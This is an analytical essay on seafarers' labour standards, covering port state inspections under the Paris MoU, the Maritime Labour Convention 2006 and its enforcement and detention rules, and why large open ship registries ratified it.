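But inspection may not have caused the whole fall. Paris inspectors paid special attention to ships with several recent deficiencies, and such ships tend to have fewer the next time even without any intervention. If a ship that usually has about four deficiencies is inspected when it has nine, the next inspection will probably find fewer, because nine was unusual for that ship. The worst ships may also have been scrapped or have stopped trading to Sweden, which would remove them from the repeat inspections. And a second inspector may have been less thorough after seeing a recent report.

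Other rules were changing at the same time. By 1998, some ships had to adopt the International Safety Management Code, which requires companies to run a documented safety system. *The ISM code in the context of Swedish port state control statistics*, by Mejia, Mukherjee and Akselsson, compared ships that had to meet this deadline with ships that did not. It found several indications that the code could improve inspection results, so the code may account for some of the 63%.

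Comparing inspected ships with similar uninspected ones would help to show whether inspections reduced deficiencies, but inspectors' records don't cover uninspected ships. Choosing ships for inspection at random would at least avoid picking them at their worst. Even then, the result would mostly concern safety equipment. Total deficiencies could fall by 63% without any change in whether sailors were paid.

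### Why labour stayed a minor part of inspections

Under the 1982 Paris memorandum, surveyors were to check only six of the eleven subjects in the appendix to Convention No. 147. The Dutch transport minister led a 1987 effort to widen the list, and a working group looked for further labour requirements that surveyors could inspect "objectively". By the end of 1991 the Paris authorities had settled on the division below, which left the original six in place.

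| Surveyors could inspect and, if necessary, detain the ship | Surveyors could pass complaints to the flag state |
|---|---|
| Minimum age | Employment contracts |
| Medical examinations | Repatriation |
| Accident prevention | Care of sick and injured sailors |
| Crew accommodation | Freedom of association |
| Food and catering | Collective bargaining |
| Officers' certificates | |

A sailor stranded without a ticket home could complain in Rotterdam, but the Dutch surveyor would refer the matter to the flag state's consul. That state's own neglect might have left the sailor with nowhere else to go for help. The literature Payoyo reviewed suggested that most of seafarers' problems concerned wages, repatriation and wrongful dismissal, and these were the areas where the port authorities did least.

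Some of this caution was reasonable. A surveyor can see a broken toilet or an empty food store within minutes, but checking a wage claim requires contracts and accounts, which the owner may have falsified. If a surveyor misread a contract and detained a ship, the port state could also face a claim for compensation. Surveyors were usually experts on ships. The IMO's 1995 procedures call for an experienced officer qualified to survey ships for a flag state, and that background is more useful for judging a lifeboat than a pay dispute.

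The ILO thought ports could do more. Its 1990 guidelines for labour inspections allowed ports to actively investigate compliance with all the standards in the convention and, in some cases, to detain ships. The Paris authorities referred to these guidelines in their memorandum without adopting them. They regarded the memorandum as a maritime safety instrument, and ports could still legally detain a ship only over a clear hazard. Payoyo asks whether a port could hold a well-provisioned ship on which nobody had ever been paid. It probably could not, unless someone could show that the lack of pay endangered the ship or the crew's health.

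Safety inspections may have helped crews anyway. A Canadian marine surveyor told Payoyo that ships with safety problems usually had serious labour problems too. If so, detaining a ship for bad lifeboats would put pressure on many owners who mistreated their crews. But it would not make them pay the wages they owed, and a safe ship with an unpaid crew could still leave port.

Disasters kept drawing attention to safety. Many people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and in the Scandinavian Star disaster of 1990. Governments concluded that ports had paid too little attention to human error, and from July 1992 Paris inspectors also checked how crews worked. They could, for example, ask a crew to carry out a fire drill or check whether key members shared a language. Inspectors now dealt more closely with sailors, but mainly to test their competence. An ILO official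 had objected in 1991 that talk of human error often ignored why people made mistakes, and that working conditions affected how alert they were. Tired or demoralised sailors presumably make more mistakes, but the Paris authorities did not start checking contracts for this reason.

The IMO's 1995 procedures kept the same emphasis, defining a substandard ship by its hull, machinery, equipment, operational safety and crew numbers, and leaving out living conditions and pay. To inspect under Convention No. 147, ports had to use the separate ILO guidelines.

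Convention No. 147 made inspection harder. By 1987 the ILO had adopted 36 maritime conventions, of which about 30 were still effective, and No. 147 referred inspectors to a selection of them, sometimes with a choice of older and newer versions. Its appendix offered three alternatives on minimum age alone, and the Paris authorities' 1982 guidelines set the limit at only 14. The convention also did not give ships a general labour certificate that a surveyor could examine on boarding. Safety inspections started from such documents, so labour checks did not fit easily into the routine.

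The share of recorded deficiencies that concerned labour seems to have changed little. In 2010 it averaged about 8.5% across the regional agreements that Fotteler and colleagues examined, although they counted somewhat different items from Payoyo. Ntovas lists the need to consolidate the old standards and enforce them better among the main reasons for a new convention. Seafarers needed a single text that covered pay and repatriation as well as cabins and food. They also needed port inspectors to have documents to check and the power to detain ships for more than immediate hazards.

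## The 2006 convention and how a port enforces it

In January 2001, the representatives of shipowners and unions on the ILO's Joint Maritime Commission jointly called for a single convention that would combine as many of the old standards as possible. Governments agreed that December, and the drafting took most of the next four years. Doumbia-Henry, Devlin and McConnell (2006), who all worked for the ILO or advised it, write in *The Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 Consolidates Seafarers' Labour Instruments* that owners and unions thought the contents of the old conventions were sound but saw that countries applied them unevenly and often had not ratified them. There was also a worry that, as other rules on shipping tightened, labour would be the one cost that owners could still cut.

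Shipowners who already paid for decent cabins and regular wages had a reason to want more regulation, because they were losing business to owners who did not. The ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 (MLC, 2006) Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) gives the convention two aims: protecting seafarers everywhere, and protecting owners who treat them properly from unfair competition. A rule that every ship had to meet would add little to the better owners' costs while considerably raising those of their cheaper rivals.

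The ILO's conference in Geneva adopted the convention on 23 February 2006 by 314 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to MercoPress' *UN treaty guarantees merchant sailors' rights* (2006). Delegates vote individually, and each country may send four, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. The result shows that the three groups had thoroughly settled their differences beforehand, but it is weaker evidence that governments were ready to act, because a vote for the text did not commit any country to ratify it.

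Article X lists the 37 older instruments that the convention replaces, the earliest from 1920. They include Convention No. 147 and its 1996 protocol. The list leaves out a few older conventions, including those on seafarers' identity documents and pensions.

### Binding and non-binding parts

The convention runs to more than 100 pages. It opens with 16 Articles on general rights and duties, followed by Regulations, which state the basic requirements on each subject, and a Code with the details. Part A of the Code is binding and Part B is guidance. Provisions on the same subject share a number, so Regulation 1.1, Standard A1.1 and Guideline B1.1 all concern minimum age.

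An explanatory note, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Maritime Labour Convention* (2006), uses the ship's medicine chest to show how the two parts of the Code work. Part A requires every ship to carry one, and Part B recommends how to store, use and maintain the contents. A flag state must give this advice "due consideration", but it may make other arrangements if they keep the medicines usable. If it follows Part B, it can be sure the ILO will accept its rules. Port inspectors may enforce only the binding parts of the convention, which do not include Part B.

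Countries also have some freedom over Part A. Under Article VI, a country that cannot apply a standard as written may adopt a "substantially equivalent" measure, a phrase that Convention No. 147 used but did not define. The measure must now serve the general purpose of the standard and give effect to it, but the country only has to satisfy itself that it does so. The main safeguard is that the flag state must declare the substitute in the ship's papers, where a port inspector can read it. Doumbia-Henry and colleagues defend this flexibility as necessary for wide ratification. It also means that two ships can both comply while their crews live under somewhat different rules.

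Changing an old ILO convention usually meant negotiating a new one and waiting for each country to ratify it. Amendments to the 2006 convention's Articles and Regulations still need ratification, but the Code has a faster procedure called tacit acceptance, which the ILO adapted from IMO treaties. A committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers must first adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority. Governments have half the votes and the other two groups a quarter each. The majority must include at least half the votes in each group, so governments cannot pass an amendment that most shipowners or most seafarers vote against. The ILO's conference must then approve it, also by two-thirds.

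After that, members normally have two years to object, and those that do not are counted as accepting the amendment. It fails only if more than 40% of members object and the objectors have at least 40% of the members' tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands probably have enough combined tonnage to meet the second condition, but three countries are far too few to meet the first. An amendment that passes takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every member that has not objected or opted out. Other members may then stop recognising an objecting country's certificates on the subject of the amendment, in which case its ships lose some of their protection from inspection.

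In practice, amendments come into force about two and a half years after the conference approves them. It approved one set in June 2022, which came into force on 23 December 2024, according to the Shipowners' Club's *The 2006 Maritime Labour Convention*. The next set, approved in June 2025, should take effect in December 2027, according to TSO's *Compendium of Maritime Labour Instruments* (2026).

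The convention could come into force only 12 months after at least 30 countries, with at least 33% of the world's gross tonnage, had ratified it. This threshold was higher than Convention No. 147's. It delayed the start and was hard to meet without some of the large open registries, but it ensured that the convention would apply to a large part of the world fleet from the first day.

### What the convention requires

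The Regulations and Code fall into five Titles. The table gives one requirement from each.

| Title | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum requirements for working on a ship | Nobody under 16 may work on board |
| 2 | Conditions of employment | The owner must pay wages at least once a month |
| 3 | Accommodation, recreation, food and catering | Food and drinking water must be adequate for the voyage |
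| 4 | Health, medical care, welfare and social security | Sailors can see a doctor or dentist in port at no cost |
| 5 | Compliance and enforcement | Larger ships on international voyages must carry a labour certificate |

Under the convention, each flag state must either limit work to 14 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days, or require at least ten hours of rest in any 24 and 77 hours in any seven days. Sailors may split the daily rest into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long.

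The option that sets minimum rest allows a much longer working week than the one that caps work. It requires 77 hours of rest a week, so a crew can be on duty for 91 hours, an average of 13 hours a day without a day off. Some of that time may go on short breaks, which do not count as rest. The other option limits work to 72 hours a week, 19 hours less. The convention also bases normal hours on an eight-hour day with one day of rest a week, but a flag state can let crews work far longer than that without breaking the limits.

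The binding rules on wages cover how sailors are paid, not how much. An owner must pay in full what the employment agreement promises, give each sailor a monthly account, and offer a way to send money home at a reasonable charge. Sailors also earn at least two and a half days of paid leave for each month of work, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 476 (M) Amendment 2 MLC 2006 important advice for seafarers* (2024), a British government notice. These rules help sailors whose employers break the agreement, but they do little about the unions' older complaint that owners use open registries to offer lower wages.

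Article II of the convention excludes fishing vessels, warships and naval auxiliaries, traditional craft such as dhows and junks, and ships that stay in inland or sheltered waters. Fishing crews have a separate ILO convention, adopted in 2007. For ships of less than 200 gross tons that make no international voyages, a government may replace some details of the Code with its own rules after consulting owners and unions. The cabin construction requirements apply only to ships built after the convention took effect for their flag state.

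The convention defines a seafarer broadly, as anyone who works on board in any capacity, so waiters on a cruise ship have the same basic rights as its deckhands. An ILO committee of experts regards cadets as seafarers too, but the Paris MoU's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2026), the current instruction for European inspectors, notes that not everyone accepts this. It tells inspectors to apply the convention in full to a cadet who does ordinary ship's work beyond the training programme.

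### Certificates and ships from outside the convention

The 2006 convention gave inspectors two general labour documents to start from, the Maritime Labour Certificate and the Declaration of Maritime Labour Compliance. Convention No. 147 had provided none. Ships of 500 gross tons or more must carry both if they sail internationally or work between ports in a foreign country. Smaller ships must meet the same standards but need no certificate unless the owner asks for one.

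The flag state, or a private body acting for it, inspects the ship and issues the certificate for up to five years. The first part of the declaration sets out the flag state's national rules on each certified subject, including any exemptions or equivalent measures. In the second part, the shipowner explains how the ship will keep to those rules between inspections. The convention originally had 14 certified subjects, including wages, hours, food and complaint procedures, and later amendments brought the number to 16.

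Under Regulation 5.2.1, port states must accept a ship's maritime labour certificate and declaration of maritime labour compliance as prima facie evidence of compliance, which stands until something contradicts it. An inspector who finds these documents in order normally ends the inspection there. This saves time for inspectors and for owners of well-run ships, but a certificate from a careless flag state initially carries the same weight as one from a careful state.

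Article V(7) requires each member country to ensure that ships from non-member countries "do not receive more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries, so that owners gain nothing by registering in a country that stays out. The Paris authorities had already applied this rule of no more favourable treatment to labour standards by agreement.

Read literally, the clause forbids only better treatment, so a port could satisfy it by giving all ships the same quick check. But that check consists of reading a certificate, and only a country that has ratified the convention can issue a valid one. Some non-member countries instead give their ships certificates of voluntary compliance, which a port may consider but need not, according to the ILO's FAQ. The ILO's *Guidelines for port State control officers carrying out inspections* (2009) therefore skip the document review for non-members'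 ships and allow the inspector to begin a more detailed inspection at once. The Paris MoU goes further and instructs its inspectors to carry one out.

Inspectors have less to guide them on these ships. A member's declaration states which national rules apply, so the inspector can check the ship against them. Without one, the inspector has to judge the ship against the convention itself, whose wording is often general. The ILO's guidelines keep the older test of whether conditions are "compatible with the aims" of the convention, and the master may produce national rules or other evidence that they are. A strict inspector can therefore demand more than a lenient one.

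Article V(7) also does not apply to ships that trade only between non-member countries. The United States and many Gulf states had still not ratified the convention in 2026, according to the trade magazine Naftika Chronika. Their ships have to meet its standards when they call at members' ports.

A port also cannot provide everything that a flag state owes a crew. On a ship from a non-member country, sailors may have no proper complaint procedure on board and no flag authority that will investigate their case. They may also lack insurance to cover their wages and fares home if the owner disappears. The British notice warns sailors of these risks because the convention requires members to advise their citizens about working under such flags.

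### From the document check to a full inspection

A port state does not have to inspect any particular ship. Regulation 5.2.1 says that a foreign ship "may" be inspected, and the ILO's FAQ confirms that the decision is discretionary. A country that does inspect must have an effective inspection system and report on it to the ILO. According to the guidelines, an effective system requires, above all, enough trained officers. The firmer commitments to inspect come from regional agreements such as the Paris MoU, which includes the convention among the instruments its members enforce.

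The inspector first checks that the certificate and declaration are complete and have an English text or translation, and that the certificate is in date and has been signed and stamped by an authorised body. The inspector also forms an impression of the ship on the way in. In Europe the initial check covers more papers, including employment agreements, medical certificates, records of work or rest, and proof of insurance. This goes somewhat beyond the convention's wording, although the ILO's guidelines let inspectors look at supporting documents when needed to verify the certificate.

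If everything is in order, the inspection ends there. Standard A5.2.1 gives four grounds for continuing with a more detailed inspection:

- The documents are missing, invalid, incomplete or falsely maintained.
- There are clear grounds to believe that conditions on board breach the convention.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that the ship changed flag to avoid complying with the convention.
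- Someone has complained about specific working or living conditions on board.

Any of these allows the inspector to continue but does not usually require it. The inspector must continue if the suspected conditions could be a clear hazard to the crew's safety, health or security, or if there are grounds to suspect a serious breach of the convention. For example, the inspector may choose whether to continue over a missing signature, but must continue after a credible report that the drinking water is making the crew ill.

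Inspectors may examine a ship in more detail if they have reasonable grounds to believe it changed flag to avoid complying with the convention. They can trace its former flags through its Continuous Synopsis Record, which the SOLAS safety convention requires. The ILO's guidelines suggest checking whether serious deficiencies were still outstanding when the ship changed flag and whether they are missing from the new flag's records. The old flag state may also report that it had trouble making the owner comply. The owner can answer with a legitimate reason for the change, such as new financing.

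"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the "clear grounds" required when an inspector suspects poor conditions, which makes sense because an owner's motive is hard to prove. An owner who changed flag to avoid the rules faces only a closer inspection, with no penalty for the change itself. This ground matters most when a ship moves between members' registers, since a ship that moves to a non-member's flag loses its valid certificate anyway.

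For the first three grounds, the detailed inspection can in principle cover all 16 subjects. A complaint usually limits the inspection to the matter complained of, unless the officer finds other problems. On a ship that appears well run, the officer may look closely at only a few subjects and stop if they are satisfactory.

Much of the inspection depends on comparing the ship's documents with what the crew say. To check wages, the inspector can ask for contracts, payroll records and pay slips. A second set of wage accounts is itself a deficiency. To check rest, the inspector can compare the official records of rest hours with the bridge and engine-room logbooks, where an entry at 3 a.m. may show that a sailor recorded as resting was working.

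The inspector can also interview sailors in private. The Paris instruction recommends picking names from the crew list in front of the master, so that the choice looks impartial, and including some sailors whom the inspector did not meet on the tour of the ship. The inspector should avoid the sailors' rest periods and see them one at a time in a closed room, each for about the same length of time, so that a long interview does not reveal who had the most to say. These precautions are sensible, but the sailors still have to live with the master after the inspector leaves.

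### When the ship may not sail

An inspector who finds deficiencies must tell the master immediately and set deadlines for correcting them. In most cases the ship can then leave. If the deficiencies are significant or relate to a complaint, the inspector must also inform the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in the port state, and may notify the flag state and the next port. If the owner has done nothing about the deficiencies by the time the ship arrives there, the failure can justify another detailed inspection, and the deficiency may count as a repeated breach.

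Standard A5.2.1 requires the inspector to take steps to stop a ship from sailing on either of two grounds for detention. The first is a clear hazard to the safety, health or security of seafarers. The second is "a serious or repeated breach" of the convention, including a breach of seafarers' rights.

The second ground is the main advance on Convention No. 147, which let ports act only against clear hazards and did not oblige them to act at all. A breach can now be serious because of its nature or because there are many defects. A single sailor under 16 is enough, while it may take several defects in the cabins or galley if none of them endangers anyone. The ILO's guidelines also list falsified wage accounts and wages that have gone unpaid repeatedly or for a significant period. Payoyo asked whether a port could hold a well-provisioned ship on which nobody had been paid. A port now can, and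 must if the breach is serious.

The convention thus lets a port state choose whether to inspect a ship, but requires it to detain the ship if an inspection finds a serious breach. A government that wants to keep its port busy can avoid the duty to detain by sending few inspectors, though it would then struggle to show the ILO that its system was effective.

The ship can leave once the owner has corrected the serious breaches or the inspector has accepted a plan for correcting them quickly. In judging a plan, the inspector considers factors like the length of the voyage, the danger to the crew, the ship's record, and whether the port can make the repair. The ILO's guidelines recommend a signed document with deadlines, in which the owner agrees to further checks and is warned that another port may stop the ship. In the Paris MoU region, the owner must first get the plan approved by the flag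 state or the private body that acts for it. The port authority then keeps a warning in the shared database until the owner finishes the work.

Such plans are better suited to a ventilation fan awaiting a spare part from abroad than to unpaid wages. An owner can transfer money from anywhere in a few days, and the port loses most of its influence once the ship has left. A cautious inspector would therefore want to confirm payment before releasing the ship, although the convention does not require this.

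When a port holds a ship, it must immediately notify the flag state, invite it to send a representative, and set a deadline for its reply. It must also inform the local shipowners' and seafarers' organisations. The flag state can then offer an explanation or put pressure on the owner, but the port does not need the flag state's permission to hold the ship.

Ports must also make "all possible efforts" to avoid unduly detaining or delaying a ship, and must compensate the owner for losses if they fail. The claimant has to prove the claim. The risk of a claim may still discourage an inspector from holding a ship over a disputed pay slip, but the safeguard is fair, because an idle ship can quickly lose its owner a great deal of money.

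### Complaints from the crew

As under Convention No. 147, unions and other interested parties can complain to the port. Regulation 5.2.2 adds a separate procedure, which members must offer, for seafarers who want the port to deal with their own case. The ILO thinks they can probably use a representative. A seafarer may complain about a breach of any binding requirement of the convention, even one outside the 16 certified subjects.

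The officer first investigates whether the complaint calls for a detailed inspection and asks whether the sailor has tried the complaint procedure on board. The ILO's guidelines say that sailors do not have to use it, and fear of reprisal is a good reason for going straight to the port. But an officer who thinks the sailor should have tried it first may suggest that and take no further action. Otherwise the officer hears from the master and the owner and tries to settle the matter on the ship.

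If the officer finds a hazard or a serious or repeated breach, the rules on detention apply. If the problem is less serious and remains unsettled, the officer must give the flag state a deadline to provide advice and a plan to correct it. If that fails, the port state sends a report to the head of the ILO and informs the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations. The ILO can record the case and bring it to others' attention, but it cannot order the owner to pay anyone. For lesser breaches, a sailor may therefore have to rely on the same flag state that overlooked the problem.

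The two sets of guidance differ on how much to trust the flag state. Under the ILO's guidelines, the officer may leave the case to the flag state once it has shown that it has effective procedures and has submitted an acceptable plan. The Paris instruction ends the inspector's involvement when the flag state says it will resolve the matter and provide a plan by the deadline. The ILO's version protects the sailor better, because a flag state that wants to keep a customer can easily promise action without taking it. The Paris authorities have a partial safeguard. If a complaint is still open when the ship leaves, a warning stays in their database until they receive proof of a solution or another member carries out a satisfactory inspection.

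Port states must take steps to keep seafarers' complaints confidential, but a sailor may not remain anonymous to the Paris inspectors, who may ask for a name and position before acting. On a small ship, the master may be able to guess who complained from the subject of the complaint, such as the cook's overtime. The convention requires flag states to prohibit and penalise retaliation, but a flag state that hasn't joined the convention has no such duty.

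### Two ships with the same unpaid wages

Suppose two bulk carriers, the Alder and the Birch, arrive in Antwerp on the same day. Each has 20 sailors who have not been paid for three months. The sailors earn an average of $1,500 a month, so each owner owes $90,000. The Alder is registered in a country that has ratified the convention, and the Birch in one that has not. The port sends an inspector to both.

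The master of the Alder produces a valid certificate and a complete declaration, but neither shows whether the crew received last month's wages. The inspector also looks at the employment agreements, which show only what the owner promised to pay. If the ship is clean and nobody complains, the inspection may end there and the Alder may leave with its crew still unpaid.

The Birch has no valid certificate, so the Paris instruction calls for a more detailed inspection. The inspector can choose which subjects to examine, and wages are one of the options. An inspector who asks for the payroll and talks to several sailors in private will probably discover the missing pay, unless the owner has falsified the accounts and the crew are too frightened to speak. In this case, the crew of the ship from outside the convention have the better chance of help that day. In a port outside the Paris region,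 an inspector might have more freedom to let the Birch go after a brief inspection.

Suppose that a sailor on the Alder telephones a union inspector, who reports the unpaid wages to the port authority. The complaint is a ground for a detailed inspection, which the officer has to carry out because three months without pay could be a serious breach. The payroll confirms the complaint. From this point the officer must treat the two ships in much the same way, holding both and notifying both flag states. Wages unpaid for two months or more may also be a sign of abandonment, which has its own procedure.

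If each ship normally earns $15,000 a day, six days in port cost its owner as much as the unpaid wages. Paying the crew is then cheaper, whichever flag the ship flies. The Alder's crew have a further advantage because their flag state, unlike the Birch's, has a duty under the convention to make the owner comply after the ship leaves Antwerp.

The result is less certain if the owners dispute the debt. They might produce receipts that the crew say they signed under pressure, or claim that the money is on its way. If an inspector cannot confirm on board that wages are unpaid, the Paris instruction suggests passing the case to another authority ashore, or putting the crew in touch with a union or someone else who can help them bring a legal claim. The ship might then sail before the crew have been paid.

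## Why the largest open registries ratified, 2006 to 2013

Liberia was the first country to ratify the Maritime Labour Convention, on 7 June 2006, fifteen weeks after the vote in Geneva. The Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama followed. These four open registries had the largest fleets in the world at the time, and some owners had joined them to spend less on crews. By ratifying, their governments promised to inspect these owners' ships and hold them to the new standards.

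### The order of ratification

The table gives the dates for the main registers and for several countries whose companies own large fleets.

| Country | Date of ratification |
|---|---|
| Liberia | 7 June 2006 |
| Marshall Islands | 25 September 2007 |
| Bahamas | 11 February 2008 |
| Panama | 6 February 2009 |
| Norway | 10 February 2009 |
| Singapore | 15 June 2011 |
| Cyprus | 20 July 2012 |
| Greece | 4 January 2013 |
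| Malta | 21 January 2013 |
| Japan | 5 August 2013 |
| United Kingdom | 7 August 2013 |
| Germany | 16 August 2013 |
| China | 12 November 2015 |

Panama's ratification took the convention past the 33% of world tonnage it needed to come into force. Marine Link's *Panama Ratifies Maritime Labour Convention* (2009) put Panama's share of the world's merchant fleet at nearly 25%, and the combined share of the four registries that had ratified at more than 40%. But the convention also needed ratification by 30 countries, so it still needed 26 more. Each country counted equally towards the 30 regardless of its tonnage, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, which joined in January 2010.

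The 30th ratification came on 20 August 2012, according to the ILO's *Milestone Ratifications of Seafarers’ Labor Rights Charter* (2012). Russia and the Philippines ratified that day. The convention took effect a year later in the first 30 countries to ratify. Seafarers' Rights International's *when does the mlc apply* lists these countries, which include smaller open registries such as Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

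European governments, which had complained about open registries for decades, were mostly slower to ratify. In 2007 the European Union asked its members to try to ratify by the end of 2010, and only Spain and Bulgaria did. The delay does not prove that the others were reluctant, because some countries, including Canada, Australia and Singapore, normally change their own law before they ratify a treaty, and this one involved both labour and transport ministries.

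By January 2026, the ILO counted 112 parties with more than 96% of the world's gross tonnage, according to *20 Years of the Maritime Labour Convention* (Arnette, 2026), written for a federation of seafarers' unions. The share had already passed 96% when Oman became the 100th party in 2022 (Cyprus Shipping News, *Maritime Labour Convention reaches 100th ratification*, 2022). The dozen countries that joined afterwards therefore added very little tonnage.

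### What ratification cost a registry

Ratifying early placed almost no burden on a country at first. The convention imposed no duties until a year after the 30th ratification, so Liberia had more than seven years to prepare. If fewer than 30 countries had ratified, Liberia would never have had to comply.

The standards were also fairly easy to accept. The International Chamber of Shipping's *ILO MLC Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the convention mostly keeps existing standards. Negotiators moved into the non-binding Part B many details that had stopped governments from ratifying the older conventions. The option of equivalent measures and the exemption for existing ships' cabins also made compliance easier. Liberia had less to change than some countries because it had been a party to Convention No. 147 since 1981.

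Above all, the convention did not set wage levels, so the registries could ratify it and still offer shipowners cheap crews, the main saving from registering with them.

Arnette argues that inadequate minimum standards are as much of a problem as poor enforcement. In the foreword to the same report, the federation's director, Mark Dickinson, expects that more countries may opt out of amendments if the standards rise meaningfully, especially on hours of work and rest. The unions have an interest in calling the present standards low, but admitting that higher ones might drive countries away does not help their case.

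The economist Scott Barrett describes this trade-off for climate agreements in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He argues that a treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. The first two are easy to achieve without the third. Nearly every country joined the 1992 framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. By the same reasoning, 112 ratifications are weak evidence that the labour convention required much change.

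But low cost does not explain who joined first. If ratification was cheap for everyone, small open registries should have joined as readily as large ones. Some did, including Palau, Togo and Tuvalu in 2012, but Mongolia joined only in 2015, Sierra Leone in 2022 and Comoros in 2024. Low cost removed an obstacle, but the largest registries must also have expected to gain something.

### What shipowners wanted

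A registry's customers are shipowners, and the better employers among them supported the convention because it would raise their cheaper rivals' costs. Governments consulted their shipping industries before joining. ILO missions to Panama in 2007 and 2008 discussed the convention with the labour ministry, the maritime authority, and representatives of employers and workers. Singapore ratified with the support of its maritime industry, its employers' federation and the unions, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Singapore is First Asian Country to Ratify the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2011).

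But the shipowners who used these registries were probably not all eager for stricter rules. Vuillemey finds that shipping firms have increasingly used flags of convenience and put each ship in a separate company, and that a dominant motive is avoiding regulation and legal liability. The study concerns corporate responsibility in general rather than crew conditions. The owners who spoke for the industry in Geneva were probably better employers than many who stayed silent.

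A wish for equal costs also does not explain why Liberia ratified first. Until its rivals joined, or ports began enforcing the convention on everyone, Liberia risked losing shipowners who disliked the convention. The long delay before entry into force kept this risk small. Once it had ratified, Liberia had good reason to want the other registries to follow. Its registry claimed to have "consistently led the way in pushing for swift overall ratification" (Maritime Professional, *Liberia Welcomes MLC Code; Trains Inspectors*, 2012).

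### Reputation

According to the same announcement, Liberia was a world leader in safety and seafarers' welfare and was adding inspectors qualified for the new convention. Panama's leaders had also publicly committed to ratifying. Its vice-president raised the prospect of ratification at the 2006 conference, and its president repeated the promise as guest of honour at the ILO's conference in June 2008. In January 2009 he signed the convention's provisions into national law, a month before Panama ratified.

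These statements show that the registries wanted credit for joining. They are poor evidence of why the registries joined, since a government acting for purely commercial reasons would have said much the same. Early ratification was also an easy way to look responsible, because it required no immediate action. Panama's new law is somewhat better evidence of serious intent.

A registry's reputation also has commercial value, which is hard to separate from the fear of inspection. Regional port authorities publish detention records by flag, and inspectors pay more attention to ships whose flags have bad records. A registry may care about its reputation mainly because a bad one delays its customers' ships.

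### Fear of delay in port

The chapter "Exclusion as incentive" in DeSombre's *Flagging standards* (2006) is about clubs, groups whose members enjoy benefits that they can deny to outsiders. DeSombre argues that the savings from low standards can disappear if states, international organisations and private groups together exclude low-standard ships from the advantages of global trade. Open registries then come under pressure to raise their standards, though they do not necessarily match the strictest traditional maritime countries. Competition between flags therefore moves standards towards the middle rather than the bottom.

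Membership of the labour convention gave registries a selling point, because only members could issue certificates that ports had to accept. The International Chamber of Shipping told owners that the convention "favours ships from ratifying countries" and that certificates should reduce long delays in foreign ports. A registry outside the convention would have had to explain to good customers why their ships faced closer inspection than a competitor's.

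The timing partly supports this explanation. The first 30 ratifications took six and a half years, but nearly twenty more countries joined in the year before ports began to enforce the convention, including Malta and Greece, which both had large fleets. Some of these governments may just have happened to finish their legislation then, but they also had good reason to finish it before their ships faced closer inspection.

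Fear of inspections alone makes it harder to explain why the four largest registries ratified. When Liberia joined, no port could yet enforce the convention, and its ratification helped bring the convention closer to taking effect. Together the four had over 40% of world tonnage, so by staying out they could have made the 33% condition much harder to meet. Registries that feared only inspections might have done better to wait and see whether the convention came into force at all.

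The largest open registries may have thought that waiting would not help. European ports had been inspecting crew conditions since 1982 and could tighten inspections without Liberia's agreement. If stricter enforcement was coming anyway, a single convention with standard certificates was better for a registry than different demands in each port. On this reading, fear of delay and the owners' wish for equal rules supported each other, and the modest standards made it easy to act on both. This explanation seems the most plausible, although the dates alone cannot confirm it.

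### When complying is cheaper

A simple model shows why the number of enforcing ports matters so much. Assume that an owner cares only about money and complies when the expected losses from inspection exceed the saving from poor conditions. The expected loss in a year is:

port calls × chance of inspection × chance of detention × cost of detention

A ship risks detention for poor conditions only at ports that enforce the convention. In an illustrative case, a bulk carrier makes 20 port calls a year. Each call at an enforcing port carries a 10% chance of inspection, and an inspection that finds poor conditions leads to detention 20% of the time. Each detention costs the owner $150,000, or ten days' earnings at $15,000 a day. The owner saves $30,000 a year by buying poor food and neglecting the cabins.

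If all 20 calls are at enforcing ports, the expected loss is 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × $150,000, or $60,000. The table shows the expected loss when only some ports enforce the rules.

| Share of calls at enforcing ports | Expected yearly loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,000 | Keep poor conditions |
| 40% | $24,000 | Keep poor conditions |
| 50% | $30,000 | No difference |
| 60% | $36,000 | Comply |
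| 90% | $54,000 | Comply |

Complying becomes cheaper for the owner once more than half of calls are at enforcing ports, even if no individual port has become stricter. Ports could get the same result by inspecting more often. If the chance of inspection doubled to 20%, the threshold would fall to a quarter of calls.

An owner who saves $90,000 by not paying the crew comes out ahead even if every port enforces the convention, because the expected loss is only $60,000. The true loss is higher, because a detained owner may also have to pay the missing wages and port authorities inspect ships with bad records more often. But the example shows why rare inspections do more to improve food than to stop wage theft, which saves the owner more.

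In the model, a registry also gains by joining because its compliant owners avoid the cost of detailed inspections. If a fully compliant ship flies a non-member's flag, each inspection is detailed and delays it by half a day, which costs the owner $7,500. If 80% of the ship's 20 calls a year are at enforcing ports and inspectors board it on 10% of those calls, the flag costs the owner $12,000 a year. If only 20% of its calls are at enforcing ports, the cost falls to $3,000. Liberia's government earns less than ten cents per gross ton from its register, or under $4,000 a year from a ship of 40,000 gross tons, so it could not offset the $12,000 loss even by giving up all its revenue from the ship. The real delay may be much smaller, since inspectors often work while a ship is loading.

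The owner could also trade only where nobody inspects. This keeps the $30,000 saving and removes the risk of detention, but gives up any cargo that has to pass through an enforcing port. A ship that earns $15,000 a day makes $30,000 in two days, so avoiding inspection is cheaper than complying only if it costs the ship less than about half a percent of its yearly earnings.

Most bulk carriers and container ships cannot practically avoid ports that enforce the convention. They go where the cargo is, and losing access to Europe would cost their owners far more than providing decent food. The calculation is different for owners whose ships already work between uninspected ports, because they give up nothing. It is also different for owners with cargo that pays extra because reputable ships will not carry it, as some tanker owners later had. More enforcing ports make avoidance more expensive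 for ordinary ships, but may do little to change these owners' decisions.

### Treaties that grow by themselves

In the model, each port that starts enforcing the convention makes compliance more attractive at the next one. In his work on climate policy, Barrett looks for treaties in which countries' decisions to join reinforce each other similarly. Such a treaty can be self-enforcing because, once enough countries have joined, each one does better by taking part, even if nobody punishes those that stay out.

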